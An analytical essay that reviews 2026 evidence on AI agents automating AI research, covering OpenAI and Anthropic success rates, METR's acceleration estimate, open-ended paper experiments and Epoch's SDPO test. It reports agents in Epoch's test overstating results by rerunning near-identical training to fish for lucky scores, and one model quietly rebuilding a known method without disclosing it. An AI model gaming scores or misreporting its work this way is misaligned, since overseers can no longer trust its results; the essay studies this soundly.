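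In directed research, a person sets the question and an agent does the work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue and what to scale up. They also had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

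OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on November 18, estimates how often agents succeed without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Part of this increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI warned. For example, if agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 50% to 80% would raise the overall success rate from 35% to 50%, even though the agents are no better. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust their agents more, in which case the increase would understate the agents' improvement. Comparing tasks of similar length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since two four-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

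Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

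These are the recollections of a few employees, but they are more direct evidence about research taste than any success rate. Some of the researchers also said that agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking. One had no confidence that people would keep having better ideas than agents for long.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research Claude leads, which it defines as doing the work under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the growth could be exaggerated if those models overrate the kind of work newer models do. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, because one decision about a large training run can matter more than a hundred routine experiments.

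### Research with a clear score

AI agents now sometimes beat experts when they can test an idea and get a numerical score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several examples. Prime Intellect reported that its agents exceeded its human baseline in a large automated search for faster ways to run the NanoGPT speedrun. An earlier search by Si and colleagues, using Claude Opus 4.5, fell far short of the best human entry, though the two projects are hard to compare.

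Another example is the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which agents work in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This AI alignment problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The work takes a long time, but a program can score each method by measuring how well the strong model performs afterwards. The agents did better than people in a limited comparison. In both projects, people chose the problem and the measure, and the teams that built the systems also reported the results.

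*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem of this kind, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 processor-hours for experiments and no internet access.

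Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but slowed training considerably. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown and counting only the parts of the method that followed the rules. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the new method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents recognized the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

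Newer models did not solve the task either, although their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without disclosing it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and its result was still worse than the original.

So knowing the idea wasn't enough for the agents to succeed, and Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. Davidson's paradigm tax would predict something like this for such a new method. But the evidence is a handful of runs on a single method, and the agents may have failed for reasons unrelated to its newness.

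### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research in which nobody told them what to measure. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of network has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

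They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the experts. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents also began with ideas much like the authors' own but pursued them poorly. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-made datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Viet Nguyen, a co-author, objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed inside the network after trying a few without success.

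The agents could also call on AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent rejected every draft over about 15 rounds and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can do research, its judgements could serve as scores for RL, but they say their experiment can't establish this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked as accurate as the agents' own reviewer.

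Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*, includes the objection that the harness lacked guardrails and that a stricter one would solve some of the problems. That seems right for the unspent credit and the page limits the agents ignored. It is harder to see how a harness could enable agents to judge when a failed test should end a line of research.

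Earlier successes at writing whole papers are weaker evidence than they appear. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that wrote a manuscript that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the team had entered three manuscripts. At that rate, three ordinary submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance.

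A much larger experiment ended in November 2026. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks and reviewed one another's work. AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent papers by people. They rated the agents' work higher for experimental rigor (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00 for the human papers) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45) and significance (7.04 against 7.34).

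AI judges may favor writing like their own, so people need to check the large lead in rigor. The lower marks for novelty are more believable because this bias would have raised them. The organizers also noticed that agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, even though people had set the general directions.

These results would matter less if AI companies rarely needed open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on it, as opposed to raising well-defined scores. Patel's argument that AI companies only want a training recipe that works implies that raising such scores is most of the job.

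### Has research become faster?

Agents that choose poor questions can still speed up the people they work for. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below twofold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

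METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't be surprising. According to the main measurement, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

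METR's estimate is newer and more detailed than the August statement, but it varies with the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

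OpenAI's own numbers also show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's version of the index, leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, but the periods overlap, which makes any acceleration look smaller than it was.

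METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it about 1.7-fold. Staff give much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) had called an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

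But the two figures could both be true. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If half of the work goes 12 times as fast, the whole goes 1.85 times as fast, and even if that half took no time, the pace would only double. Readers debated a similar limit in response to an analysis of Anthropic's growing code output by Thomas Kwa of METR. If researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, and a project always needs both in the same proportion, faster coding can at most double what they finish. Any further code would go into trying more ideas, and the share of good ones might not rise.

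METR's index also covers well-specified tasks, so a doubled rate doesn't show that models are improving twice as fast at open-ended research. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but the pace could increase further.

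METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms would stop further progress within 12 months. This counts against Reed's expectation that missing data will delay automated AI research by years, and METR had far better access than he did. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

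### Do systems do best where scored data is plentiful?

If data explains what models can do, they should do best at work for which developers have many examples and an easy way to score attempts. The contrast between the speedrun and the two rejected papers fits this prediction. OpenAI's success rates allow a more detailed test. The table combines figures from its November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The communication, analysis and research infrastructure categories are broad and may overlap with the other rows, and the last column is a rough classification.

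| Work at OpenAI | Success without help | Can software score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Partly, by checking against what later happened |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Sometimes |
| Communication | 69% | Rarely |
| Analysis | 58% | Sometimes |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Often |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Mostly |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Partly |
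| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | Mostly |

The pattern does not hold here. Coding has more scored data than any other part of the job, but tasks that involve a lot of code rank near the bottom and communication ranks near the top.

Someone who believes in the pattern could reply that the code for serving OpenAI's models is private and specialized, so little public data resembles it. They could add that researchers may forgive a clumsy summary but not a program that crashes. Both replies are reasonable, but similar ones could excuse almost any result. A fair test would measure how much training data there is for each kind of work before looking at the success rates, then compare tasks that people find equally difficult.

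At 29% for building environments, agents are still unreliable at making material that might train their successors, so OpenAI can't yet leave that work to them. If this figure rises, the supply of environments will depend less on human experts.

The contrast between scored and open-ended research also has other explanations. Tasks with a clear score may be easier, because someone has already decided what matters and how to measure it. They are also easier to study, because an evaluator can run them hundreds of times. Grading the two papers required experts who had spent months on the same questions, so good performance on open-ended work could go unnoticed.

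However, performance can be hard to measure even on scored tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs.

A score can also help an agent during a task, whatever the model trained on. Si and colleagues' evolutionary search, for example, relied on scores but involved no training. To separate this effect from that of training, an evaluator could hide the score until the agent submits its final answer. If the agent still did well, its training had probably taught it which changes tend to work, but if its performance fell sharply, it had relied on trial and error.

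Epoch's experiment suggests that having a score is not sufficient. Sol and Fable 5 could measure every method they tried, but they did so partly to collect lucky results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their open-ended projects, where the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Having a number to beat may have encouraged the misleading reports in Epoch's experiment, although the agents in the two studies ran mostly on different models.

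### Why outsiders can't separate data from architecture

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's result on speeding up training code improved about 17-fold. The company could have achieved this with more coding environments, a better RL method, a changed architecture, a larger model or longer reasoning. Leading companies don't fully disclose their data or architectures, and they usually change several of these factors between models. Outsiders can compare an old design trained on old data with a new design trained on new data, but they never see the old design trained on new data or the new design trained on old data, which Patel and Han used to separate the effects of data and design.

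METR is confident that the faster progress at Anthropic didn't come from training compute growing faster than before. That leaves better data, better algorithms, more computing power for experiments, and better use of all three. METR also saw internal records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL, and of improvements in data efficiency. Those records might do much to show how much each factor contributed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that disclosing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

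Epoch's test shows how misleading a comparison between models can be without such information. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Owen and Bye think most of Astra's score came from having memorized the SDPO paper, partly because Astra searched the starting code for the method's name. Without that clue, readers could have mistaken the score for evidence of a better architecture, a better RL method or real skill at research.
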